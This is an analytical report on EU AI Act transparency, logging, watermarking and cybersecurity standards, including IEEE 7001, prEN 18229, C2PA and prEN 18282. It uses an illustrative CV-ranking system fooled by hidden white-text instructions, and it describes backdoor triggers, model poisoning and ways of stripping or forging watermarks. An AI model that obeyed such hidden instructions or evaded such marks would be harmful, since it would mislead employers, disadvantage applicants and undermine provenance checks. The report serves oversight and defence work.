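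Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) compared a draft of IEEE 7001 with the AI Act in *AI Watch*, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They found levels 1 and 2 well aligned with the duty to inform deployers, although the draft did not cover every item that the Act lists for the instructions. They rated the draft's guidance on logging highly because they had found little else on how to record an AI system's decisions and internal states. They doubted that the highest levels were ready for harmonised standards, because those levels called for explanations that existing methods might not reliably produce.

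### What ISO/IEC TS 6254 adds on explanations

IEEE 7001 does not specify how a system should generate explanations. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification that SC 42 published in September 2025, describes methods for generating them. Soler Garrido and colleagues considered an earlier draft of the specification complementary to IEEE 7001 for this reason.

ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) distinguishes an explanation from an interpretation. An explanation is the result of expressing the reasons for a decision in a way that humans can understand. An interpretation is the result of a human understanding those reasons, with or without an explanation. The message "low score because of a two-year gap" in CV-ranking software is an explanation. A recruiter who reads a hundred ranked CVs and notices that such gaps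 lower the score has reached an interpretation.

The specification groups the methods into four families:

- Empirical analysis studies a system's behaviour over many cases. A developer might examine its errors, or remove one component and measure what changes.
- Post hoc methods analyse a model after training. They can be local, covering a single decision such as one applicant's score, or global, covering how the model usually decides.
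- Inherently interpretable components are parts that a person can follow directly, such as a short list of rules. Publishing millions of parameters would not count, because nobody can read a decision from them.
- Architecture- and task-driven methods build explanatory material into the system's operation, for instance by splitting the task into steps or producing a written reason next to each score.

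None of this guarantees that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its decision. The ISO/IEC definitions allow unfaithful explanations because they count a statement of either a rationale or a justification as an explanation. A rationale identifies what affected the decision, while a justification only has to be a sufficient reason for it. Suppose the software gave an applicant 71 points because of hidden white text, but the applicant's ten years in sales would have been enough for that score. The white text is the rationale, but an explanation could instead cite the sales experience, which is a justification.

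The specification also allows comprehension to take priority over faithfulness in explanations for end users. This makes some sense for a rejected applicant who wants to know what to improve, but an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know the actual cause of the decision.

In the specification, "behavioural accuracy" means how well the outcomes predicted by an explanation match the system's real decisions. An explanation can score highly on this measure and still misstate how the system makes those decisions. Suppose software that ranks applicants penalises age, but is explained as favouring recent training. The explanation might still predict 95% of the rankings correctly, because younger applicants tend to have trained more recently. Its behavioural accuracy would be high, but it would conceal the age penalty, which is the fact that matters most to an applicant over 55.

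The criterion is probably missing mainly because the science is unsettled. The draft that Soler Garrido and colleagues read acknowledged that, for a number of methods, researchers did not yet know whether the explanations represent how the system decided. They criticised the draft for not comparing the methods' maturity and known limitations. The published edition has an annex on concerns and limitations and a clause on evaluating explanations, which may address part of the criticism.

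This affects how language models are scored under IEEE 7001. In 2021 its drafters considered "why" and "what if" functions beyond the state of the art in robotics, but any current chatbot will answer both questions fluently. An assessor who only checks that the function exists would award levels 3 and 4 for users. An assessor who applies the standard's definition of transparency would also have to establish that the answers are honest and relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour. ISO/IEC TS 6254 offers methods for investigating this but doesn't set a threshold the answers must meet.

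### What people want to know about generative AI

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) is a preregistered survey of 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI systems or products, and 56 policymakers and policy experts, conducted between October 2025 and April 2026. Participants rated the importance of 13 features and said whether each was available in an AI tool they used. Six of the features were user-facing, such as source citations and confidence indicators, and seven concerned governance, such as independent audits and privacy policies.

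The gap for each feature is its importance rating, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, minus the percentage of people answering yes or no who considered the feature available. For example, a feature with an importance score of 80 that half of these people considered available would have a gap of 30 points.

End-users, builders and policymakers had similar ideas of what transparency should achieve, mainly accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of end-users thought that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Priorities also changed across four scenarios with different stakes.

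The difference between end-users and builders is too large to be explained by sample size. If these were random samples, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 22% to 34% for end-users and from 43% to 63% for builders. The policymakers' interval would be about 36% to 62%, so the study doesn't show a clear difference between them and the builders. But the samples were not random. The team recruited most end-users and builders through an online platform and most policymakers through personal contacts, and only 12 of the 400 participants were in the lowest of the study's three country-income groups.

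The gap measure also has weaknesses. It combines a rating with a percentage, which are different kinds of quantity, and it depends on what people noticed rather than what the tools offered. It also leaves out people who were unsure whether a feature existed, so if many end-users were unsure because they could not find it, the true gap is larger than the reported one.

Smith and colleagues conclude that no single standard applied uniformly can deliver meaningful transparency. This supports IEEE 7001's use of a separate scale for each group, but not the content of the users' scale. A manual, a simulation, a "why" function and a "what if" function can all be provided without telling users how accurate an answer is or what happens to their data. Soler Garrido and colleagues had already suggested well-calibrated confidence measures as a simpler aid than advanced explanations. A provider could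 report accuracy under ISO/IEC 12792's headings for test results and runtime measurements, but this would help end-users only if the information reached them while they were using the system.

### Assessments of current language models

As of December 2026, no published assessment appears to apply ISO/IEC 12792 or IEEE 7001 to a current large language model. Researchers have scored such models on transparency, but with other criteria.

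One recent example is *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), which asks 21 questions about each of 39 models that German public authorities might use, for a total of 819 assessments. The questions come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which includes a documentation form. The researchers answered them using providers' websites, official model documentation and technical publications. *MÖVE* (2026), another benchmark for the German public sector, also draws on the code and compares the extent and quality of what providers disclose.

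*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) presents a framework of 8 sections and 23 subsections, built from an annex of the AI Act and a Stanford University transparency index. Its automated system scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. Interpretability and safety evaluation were found to be poorly documented for most of the models.

Researchers understandably prefer criteria linked to the AI Act, since a low score then points to a possible legal problem. The price of ISO/IEC 12792 may also deter some of them, but this can't explain the neglect of IEEE 7001, which is free. The IEEE 7001 levels may be hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The same language model can run in a chatbot with a "why" function and in CV-ranking software without one, so an assessor would have to score each product separately.

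An IEEE 7001 assessment would still cover whether an investigator could reconstruct a particular failure from the provider's records, which scores for public documentation leave out. The 21 questions in *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* cover topics such as architecture, training data and energy consumption, and a provider could answer all of them in full without keeping such records.

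## prEN 18229 and the Code of Practice on logs, instructions and model documentation

To reconstruct a failure, an investigator needs the system's records from the time and a description of what its output means. Articles 12 and 13 of the AI Act require providers of high-risk systems to supply both. prEN 18229, a draft European standard in several parts, should turn these articles into requirements that an assessor can check. Developers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have a code of practice and a documentation form instead.

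### What Articles 12 and 13 leave open

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the three purposes of the automatic logs that Article 12 requires. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in use. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

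The Act gives no specific guidance on what to record, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes, so the choice of data is mostly up to the provider. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as by cameras that pick out wanted people in a crowd. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, states that these systems must at least log the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act has no comparable list for software that ranks job applicants.

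Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*).

Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers, as quoted in RGPD's *Article 13 Transparency and provision of information to deployers*. An assessor can check whether the instructions are correct by comparing them with the provider's test records. It is harder to check whether they are comprehensible without giving them to some recruiters and asking what a score of 71 means. Being concise can also conflict with being complete, and a standard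 could help by specifying what all instructions must include.

### Which events prEN 18229-1 covers

Part 1 of the draft standard, on logging, went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026. iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, a catalogue entry with sample text, lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date. That is three months after the Commission's request expires. The date may come from the normal timetable, and the committee could finish earlier if it skips the formal vote. If the date holds and the Commission again takes three months to cite the standard, providers will have about three months to apply it before December 2027.

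The draft defines an event broadly, as a change of state or circumstances, such as a change in the system's inputs, performance, security status or data quality. An expected change that fails to occur also counts. If recruiters occasionally overrule the CV-ranking software, three months without a correction could be an event, since it may mean that they have stopped checking the rankings.

No system can log everything that fits this definition, so the draft links the choice of events to log to the purposes in Article 12. The table follows its headings, and the right-hand column is illustrative.

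| Purpose | Events to log under the draft | For the CV-ranking software |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a risk | Events that help to analyse hazardous situations | A CV contains text that a human reader cannot see |
| Recognising a substantial modification | Events that indicate a potential one | The provider replaces the language model that reads the CVs |
| Monitoring after sale | Events for the provider's post-market monitoring | Applicants over 55 reach the top 20 less often than before |
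| Monitoring in use | Events that help the deployer | A recruiter overrides a ranking |

A separate subclause covers remote biometric identification. The draft also requires the provider to continually reassess which events it logs, and it has subclauses on what to include in the technical documentation and instructions for use.

Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". The draft makes this more definite by requiring the provider to answer set questions about each hazardous situation it has identified. One question is whether any associated harm is irreversible. If it is, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it to its cause.

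An assessor can check this by comparing the provider's answer with the retention period set in the software. But the answer is open to dispute, because a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere yet can't get back a job that has gone to someone else. A provider that considers this harm irreversible may need to keep its logs for years, while one that considers it reversible avoids this particular requirement and might delete them after six months. If somebody discovers the white-text trick a year after the sale, only a provider that still has its logs can find the affected rankings.

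The draft defines traceability more narrowly than an investigator might want. For Article 12, the logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system operated within its intended purpose and matched the version placed on the market. The CV-ranking software could give full marks to a CV with hidden instructions and still pass this check, because it would be running the approved version for the approved purpose. The other requirements, on hazardous situations, therefore matter more for detecting manipulation. They help only if the provider has identified hidden text as a hazard, and the draft counts a vulnerability as a hazard only when it is itself a source of harm. A provider could wrongly treat hidden text as only a security problem and overlook the harm to an applicant who lost a place on the shortlist.

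### How ISO/IEC 24970 fits in

prEN 18229-1 relies on ISO/IEC 24970, an international draft on AI system logging, for much of the engineering. Adam Leon Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes a division of labour in which the international text contains the technical specification and the European one connects it to the law. This follows the Vienna Agreement of 1991, under which CEN and ISO try to avoid developing the same standard twice. Only the European text has the annex that maps its clauses to the AI Act, so a provider that follows ISO/IEC 24970 alone should not expect a presumption of conformity.

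The European draft names ISO/IEC 24970, EN 18286 and prEN 18228, the draft on risk management, as normative references, which means that some or all of the content of each becomes a requirement. A company therefore needs four documents to apply the logging standard, and it can't finish choosing which events to log until it has a risk assessment to base the choice on.

ISO/IEC 24970 is further along than the European draft. National bodies voted on the draft international standard between November 2025 and February 2026, and it reached the final draft stage that spring. Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July.

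The draft that went to the vote, which CEN also circulated as a European draft, distinguishes three kinds of trigger for a log entry:

- Operation: a software error, an unusual input, a potential attack or a user's request.
- Automated monitoring: signs of an adversarial attack, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's domain, or model drift, which is a gradual change in how well the model performs.
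- Human oversight: an intervention by a person, such as an override.

The drafters admit in the introduction that developers cannot fully know what is worth logging until a system is running. They also warn that logging costs money and can slow the system down. They therefore tell the provider to choose which events to log according to risk, and to explain and justify its criteria in the technical documentation. An assessor can then challenge that justification before the system goes on sale.

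### One log entry for the CV-ranking software

Suppose an applicant hides the line of white text in a CV, and the software gives the CV 71 points and ranks it 20th. The table uses the five components that the ISO/IEC draft suggests for a log entry, with invented contents.

| Component | Content | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 14 March 2028, 09:42:07, Central European Time | The software scored the CV before the recruiter opened the shortlist at 10:15 |
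| Source identifier | Scoring component, version 3.2 | Which version produced the score |
| Event code | Inference event, meaning that the model produced an output | This is a score, not an error message |
| Payload | Applicant 0217; the text extracted from the CV, including the white line; the recruiter's settings; 71 points | The software read an instruction that the recruiter could not see |
| Severity | Routine | The software noticed nothing unusual |

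The last row shows why the triggers for attacks are of limited use here. They work only when the monitoring software detects an attack, and this one succeeded because nothing detected it. The investigator has to rely on the routine log entry for an ordinary score, which a provider might not keep. A company that had never thought of hidden text could log errors in detail but store only the score for each successful ranking. After the discovery it would presumably start logging the extracted text, but this would not recover the text behind earlier scores.

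A single entry also does not show who lost out. The investigator has to connect it to the other applicants' entries to find that the person in 21st place had 70 points and that the recruiter never opened their CV. The ISO/IEC draft requires logs to make such connections possible, but only if they are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. Surprisingly, it recommends timestamps but does not require them, although any timestamp in the log must be accurate and precise enough for its purpose. The final draft may be stricter about this.

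### How providers protect the logs

A log is poor evidence if the provider's staff can alter it after a complaint. prEN 18229-1 has a subclause on log protection, coverage of the life cycle and privacy, and defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness". The ISO/IEC draft requires the organisation to identify what it needs in order to protect the integrity and confidentiality of its logs, and to consider that different people use logs for different purposes. For example, a tester may need the full text of a CV, while someone monitoring the service may need only error rates.

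The technical documentation must cover information security, the retention policy, and what happens when logging fails, for instance because the memory is full. An assessor can easily test the last item by filling the memory and checking whether the software stops ranking, overwrites old entries or continues without a record.

According to VDE, the draft also leaves a governance scheme (a set of formally adopted rules) to determine who may read, write or delete logs. Outsiders may have access only if they have permission and can guarantee that they will store the data securely, keep it confidential and delete it when they no longer need it. The draft mentions checks for tampering as an optional part of logging, so two providers could both follow it and offer evidence of quite different strength.

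Protecting privacy limits what the logs can be used to prove. The extracted text of 400 CVs contains a lot of personal data, so the draft allows providers to restrict what they log if they explain and justify the restriction. The applicant number in the example is a compromise, because the provider can store the key that links numbers to names separately. If it deletes the key, nobody can inform the applicant in 21st place. A provider that records no ages will also find it hard to monitor for age discrimination, because it cannot easily see whether older applicants are dropping down the rankings.

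### Part 2 on transparency, and a warning about its number

Part 2 of prEN 18229 should cover Article 13, as Part 1 covers Article 12. Little is public about its content beyond the scope, which StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for the transparency of AI systems. The standard is for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Drafts in progress are confidential, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

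The draft of Part 2 appears to have just reached public enquiry. DIN's catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists a draft edition dated January 2027. DIN published its July edition of Part 1 on 5 June and its September edition of Part 3 on 7 August, so the January edition of Part 2 probably came out in early December 2026.

The part numbers of prEN 18229 changed in 2026, and until then "Part 2" meant accuracy and robustness. Part 1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight, as *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards body ISS, still shows. In March 2026, ISS registered a Part 3 on transparency and human oversight (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). By July, logging was Part 1, transparency Part 2 and human oversight Part 3. Accuracy became Part 4, a project that DIN dates from 4 August.

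Some catalogue entries are out of date. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025) describes Part 2 as covering accuracy and robustness, and the German entry for the new draft combines the old title with the new abstract on transparency. The May draft of Part 1 also has the wrong number, prEN 18226-1, in its page headers. A buyer whose supplier claims to follow "prEN 18229-2" should therefore ask for the document's scope and date.

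Part 3 requires an override button, but a recruiter can't sensibly overrule a score without knowing what it means. Part 3 therefore depends on Part 2 requiring a clear description of the score. The contents list of the draft, published by DIN, includes support for interpreting outputs, training material for the people in charge, instructions for use, and testing for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

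### The separate route for general-purpose models

Articles 12 and 13 apply to high-risk systems, not to the general-purpose models inside them. If the CV-ranking company builds its software on another firm's language model, it has to provide the logs and instructions. The model's developer has separate documentation duties, which the AI Office has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

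The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps developers meet these duties. Its transparency chapter contains a Model Documentation Form, which collects the required information in one place and marks who is entitled to each item. This code is separate from the later one on labelling AI-generated content.

| Recipient | Information | How they get it |
|---|---|---|
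| AI Office and national authorities | Technical documentation, including the training process, computing power and energy consumption | On request |
| Companies that build on the model | Capabilities and limitations, acceptable uses, formats of inputs and outputs, licence | From the developer |
| The public | A summary of the content used for training | Published |

The first two rows match the division in *Comparison of transparency requirements under the EU AI Act and GDPR*, an overview by the law firm Fieldfisher. The Act requires the public summary separately from the form. Developers do not have to publish the completed form, but the code encourages them to consider releasing parts of it.

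A developer could therefore score badly in *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, which relied on public sources, and still have a complete form ready for the AI Office. A developer could also score well without having a complete form, and outsiders cannot tell which is the case.

The information for companies that build on the model must give them a good understanding of what it can and cannot do. The CV-ranking company can use this information to write its own instructions. If the developer warns that the model tends to obey commands hidden in documents, the company can filter them out and tell recruiters about the remaining risk. With only a general warning about errors, the company has to find the weakness by testing. The form describes a model but does not record what the model did on a particular day, so it cannot replace the finished product's logs.

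According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested a harmonised standard for these models. It pointed developers to the code instead.

### Whether affected people learn anything

Instructions for deployers and forms for regulators seem to leave out the person whose application the software rejected. Article 13 gives the employer the description of the score, the known risks and the test results, but does not require the employer to pass them on. The logs have the same gap, since the definition of traceability in prEN 18229-1 mentions authorities and providers but not the people affected. *Transparency in the Labyrinths of the EU AI Act* (Makauskaite-Samuole, 2025) makes a related criticism of the law as a whole, describing it as progressive but in need of fine-tuning before it forms a coherent framework for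 transparency.

Defenders of the Act can reply that Article 13 was not meant to inform applicants, because other articles do that. Article 26 requires employers to tell applicants that they are using such a system. Article 86, as the law firm Taylor Wessing summarises it, lets a person ask the deployer to explain AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that harm the person's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 50 adds notices for chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition, but these would not normally help someone whose CV the software has ranked.

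Separate documents have some merit, because a recruiter needs to know how the software behaves across hundreds of applications, while an applicant wants to know what happened to their own.

The reply is weak because an employer can explain only what it knows. If the instructions describe the score vaguely, the explanation under Article 86 will be vague too. If the provider has stored scores without the extracted text, the employer may sincerely tell the applicant in 21st place that another candidate was stronger. The applicant also has to ask for an explanation, and few people will do so if they have no reason to suspect that anything went wrong.

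The planned standards do little to close this gap. The ten subjects in the European Commission's *General FAQ* correspond to the provider's duties, and none covers the explanation that a deployer owes to an affected person. Part 2 could still help indirectly if it required the instructions to describe the score in plain language that employers could reuse in their explanations.

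## Article 50 and Content Credentials for marking AI-generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act is for people who interact with AI or see its output, such as someone who chats with a customer-service bot or sees an AI-generated picture of a flood that never happened. It covers ordinary systems as well as high-risk ones, and most of it has applied since 2 August 2026. The table summarizes the overview in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

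| Paragraph | Who must act | Duty | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | Cases where this is obvious |
| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate or alter images, video, audio or text | Mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial | Standard editing and other minor changes |
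| 50(3) | Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Inform the people exposed to the system | None for ordinary businesses |
| 50(4) | Deployers that produce deepfakes, or publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose that the content is artificial | Text under human review and editorial responsibility; lighter rules for art and satire |

All four paragraphs also have exceptions for law enforcement. A company that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

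Only the marking duty in paragraph 2 had a later date. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which also postponed the high-risk deadlines, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August. Nobody has to go back and mark content generated before August.

### What people will and won't see

The mark in paragraph 2 of Article 50 is for software to read, while the disclosure in paragraph 4 is a label for people. Article 50 requires providers to inform people by the time of first exposure. For marks, the European Commission interprets this as the moment when someone decides to check a picture and opens a detection tool, so people would not necessarily see a notice next to every AI picture.

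Visible labels are mandatory only for deepfakes and some published text. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) explains that a deepfake resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. It does not have to show an identifiable person, but a picture of a dragon would not count. Private individuals who make deepfakes for non-professional purposes are not deployers, so they do not have to label them. A social network that only distributes other people's content is not a deployer either.

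The line between editing and generating is also hard to draw. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats red-eye removal, spellchecking and machine translation as minor changes, but requires a mark when removing a person from a photo changes the photo's meaning. The CV-ranking software's score of 71 needs no mark, because short sequences of numbers fall outside the duty. If the software also wrote a summary of each CV, the provider would probably have to mark it, because the Commission lists AI-generated summaries among the changes that require marking.

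### The code of practice and its signatories

Article 50 requires marking and detection to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. In the guidelines, reliability means detection is accurate under normal conditions, and robustness means it stays accurate after alterations and attacks. Interoperability means detection works across different providers' systems.

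The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) concludes that no single technique meets all four criteria for most content. It therefore requires two layers for images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs, namely digitally signed metadata (information attached to the file) and an invisible watermark in the content itself. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply, can't carry metadata and needs only a watermark, while very short text needs neither.

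Providers that sign the code must also offer a free detection tool. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but never regulators, journalists or researchers. The tool must delete uploaded content immediately after checking it.

The code's second section covers labels. Deployers can use a free EU icon with the letters "AI" or an equivalent label. According to DLA Piper, the label should appear where people notice it without searching, such as the top corner of an image. Audio needs a spoken disclaimer at the start, and long videos should repeat the label for people who join late.

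By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed, according to a list from the European Commission (2026). The providers' section had 103 signatories and the deployers' section 219, so 56 organisations had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the providers' section. Midjourney, xAI and ByteDance are not on the list, although the law applies to them if they offer such systems in the EU.

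The European Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for demonstrating compliance. Regulators will mainly check whether signatories have done what they promised, although signing the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate, for example by comparing them with the code point by point, and can expect more requests for information.

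### How Content Credentials work

The code does not name a technology for signed metadata. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, considers C2PA the only one that meets the criteria. C2PA is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, and its format is known as Content Credentials. For an AI-generated picture it works like this:

1. The provider's software writes statements about the picture, for instance that an AI system generated it at a certain time.
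2. It computes a hash of the picture's data. A hash is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel.
3. It puts the statements and the hash into a record called a manifest, and signs the record with the provider's secret key. A certificate from an outside issuer confirms which company holds the key.
4. Anyone who receives the file can have software recompute the hash, compare it with the one in the manifest, and check the signature and the certificate.

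If everything matches, the key's holder made these statements about this exact file, and nobody has changed the statements or the file since. Editing software that supports the format can add a second manifest that refers to the first, so the file accumulates a history. When a user uploads a marked picture for further changes, the code requires AI providers to keep the existing metadata marks as far as feasible.

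If the secret key leaks, a thief can sign false statements in the provider's name. When a model runs on a user's own computer, the user could also extract any key that came with it. The code makes an exception to its rules on protecting keys for such models, so their signatures may deserve less trust.

### How watermarks work

Watermarking software typically changes many of a picture's pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that depends on a secret key. A detector with the right key measures how closely a picture fits the pattern. The pattern is spread over the whole picture, so it can survive cropping or compression, either of which would make a hash check fail.

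Watermark detection is statistical, and its limits are easiest to see with text. In one common method, the key splits the vocabulary of tokens (words or parts of words) into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours tokens from one half. About 50% of the tokens in ordinary text are favoured ones. If the share in watermarked text were 60%, a passage of 200 tokens would have about 100 favoured tokens without a watermark and 120 with one. A detector that flags passages with at least 120 would wrongly flag about 3 in 1,000 ordinary passages and miss almost half of the watermarked ones.

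With 1,000 tokens, the expected counts are 500 and 600, and a threshold of 550 keeps both error rates below 1 in 1,000. The code requires watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens but states that they may be less reliable there than in very long text. It lets providers restrict detectors for these watermarks to verified experts, which seems sensible because a teacher might otherwise use one to accuse a student of using AI based on a single page.

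### One picture on its way to a social network

Suppose someone asks an image generator for a photograph of Hamburg's main railway station under water. The provider's software has to add the watermark before it computes the hash, because the watermark changes the pixels. The table shows what happens to the image after that.

| What happens to the picture | What the signed metadata still proves | What the watermark still shows |
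|---|---|---|
| The user downloads it | The provider declared this exact file to be AI-generated | The picture came from this provider's system |
| The user crops it with a program that leaves the manifest in place | Someone changed the file after the provider signed it | Probably the same as before |
| A social network compresses it and strips the metadata | Nothing | Probably the same, and it is now the only mark |
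| Another user posts a screenshot | Nothing | Perhaps the same, with less certainty |
| Someone has another AI model redraw it to remove the mark | Nothing | Possibly nothing |

In the third row, the viewer loses information as well as a backup, because a manifest can include the time of generation and a description of later edits, while a watermark usually holds much less. The viewer also needs the right provider's detector to find the watermark.

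If someone has removed both marks, the provider may still be able to recognise the picture by its fingerprint, a condensed description it stored when generating the picture. Fingerprinting is optional under the code, as is forensic detection, which looks for typical traces of AI generation without relying on a mark. Bontcheva and colleagues did not consider forensic detection mature enough to meet the legal criteria.

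Article 50 does not prohibit the social network from stripping the metadata. The Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks, and the code only encourages signatories that run platforms to do so. Some platforms label AI content voluntarily. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026) dates Meta's approach to labelling to February 2024 and mentions a research demo that helps people check whether an image came from Meta AI.

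How often a watermark survives alteration depends on the provider's method. The code (Bontcheva et al.) lists many alterations that a mark should withstand, including screenshots, mirroring, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning, but it sets no minimum survival rate. Until recognised benchmarks emerge, providers report results from their own tests.

Two companies could both report that 95% of their marks survive, one after light compression and the other after screenshots and cropping. To compare them, an assessor would need results for the same alterations at the same strength. The assessor would also need the share of unmarked pictures that each detector wrongly flags, because a detector that flags everything would find every surviving mark.

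### Finding the right detector

IPTC points out that fact-checkers currently have to upload a picture by hand to each provider's tool. This adds work and increases the risk of false alarms. If 100 detectors each wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 unmarked pictures and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags a given genuine photo is almost 10%.

The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. They can adopt a common access method that sends each query to the relevant detectors, or join a consortium that runs a shared one. They can also add a signpost, a publicly readable signal in the content that shows which detector to use, or find a comparable solution. A signpost would reduce false alarms because one detector would usually be enough, but it might be easier to forge or remove than the watermark because anyone can read it.

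### Where ISO 22144 stands

ISO 22144 would turn Content Credentials into an international standard. ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* describes a draft that covers how to create and process manifests, use digital signatures, and decide whom to trust. The draft was on ISO's fast track, where a positive vote leads directly to publication.

The project may have moved back a stage since then. DIN's *Authenticity of Information*, a catalogue entry that includes a draft from January 2025, lists it as ISO/DIS 22144, but what appears to be a later version of the entry lists it as ISO/CD 22144. A committee draft (CD) comes before a DIS. If the project has gone back, the text will probably have to go through the three-month public enquiry again.

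A delay would also affect ISO/CD 32008, a draft standard that builds on ISO 22144 and would extend Content Credentials to PDF files. Comments on the draft closed in August 2025, according to ISO. A related standard, ISO's *Information technology — JPEG Trust* (2025), is already available but due for revision. It sets out a framework for the authenticity, provenance and integrity of media.

Companies can use Content Credentials without an ISO standard, because C2PA publishes its own specification. But regulators who want to rely on the format have no text approved by national standards bodies. There is no harmonised standard for Article 50 either, and the Commission treats providers' own watermark detectors as a temporary solution until there is one.

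### False claims and missing marks

A valid signature shows who made a claim about a file, not that the claim is true. Suppose someone displays the picture of the flooded station on a screen and photographs it with a camera that supports Content Credentials. The new file can carry a valid manifest stating that a camera took the picture, which is correct, but a viewer may conclude that the flood was real. A watermark that survived being photographed from the screen would show that the original picture was AI-generated. This is a good reason to use both signed manifests and watermarks, although they help only if someone checks both.

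Attackers can also copy a watermark onto a genuine photo, so that detectors label it as AI-generated. This could help a politician dismiss an embarrassing picture. The code requires providers to assess how well their marks resist copying, but again sets no threshold.

As DLA Piper notes, even a correct label shows only where content came from, not whether people should trust it. An AI-generated diagram can be accurate, while a genuine photo can mislead if its caption is wrong. A label also doesn't make illegal content legal. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added a separate ban on AI systems intended to create realistic intimate images of people without their consent.

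A missing mark is the weakest evidence of a picture's origin. An AI-generated picture may lack a mark because it dates from before August 2026, because someone removed the mark, or because the user ran an open model locally with marking switched off. Suppose 100 of 200 flood pictures online are AI-generated and detectors find marks on 70 of those 100. Of the 130 pictures without a detected mark, 30 (23%) are still AI-generated. A detection tool should therefore report "no mark found" and avoid wording that suggests a person made the picture.

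## prEN 18282 on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. This duty concerns attacks on the system itself, not on content it has already produced, such as stripping the watermark from a picture. The draft European standard prEN 18282, which went to public enquiry in May 2026, should turn this duty into steps that providers can follow and assessors can check.

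### Why ordinary IT security is not enough

Article 15(5) requires security measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. To address weaknesses specific to AI, it also calls for measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

Ordinary IT security mostly keeps unauthorised people out of a system. But applicants are allowed to upload CVs and data suppliers are allowed to deliver records, so either can manipulate the CV-ranking software without breaking in, and passwords and firewalls will not stop them. A hash can confirm that a supplier's file arrived unchanged, but not that the records in it are true.

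Trained AI models are also harder to repair than ordinary software, where a programmer can usually find the faulty lines and release a patch. A model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody wrote by hand. To remove a manipulation, the provider may have to retrain the model and then test whether the manipulation is gone.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already looking for gaps in AI security standards when the AI Act was still a draft, according to Digital Watch's *ENISA explores cybersecurity of AI and standardisation*.

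### The five groups of problem

The May 2026 draft, which CEN circulated to its members, defines the five groups roughly as follows. The examples about CVs are illustrations.

- Data poisoning: an attacker manipulates the data used to train a model. The draft also includes data that the system looks up while running, such as false entries in a database of universities.
- Model poisoning: an attacker manipulates the model itself, its training process or a ready-made component. The result can be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. For example, any CV with a certain phrase might get a high score.
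- Adversarial examples: an attacker makes a small change to an input that causes a large and unwanted change in behaviour. The draft's example is a noise pattern that misleads image recognition. An applicant might achieve the same by swapping a few words for synonyms.
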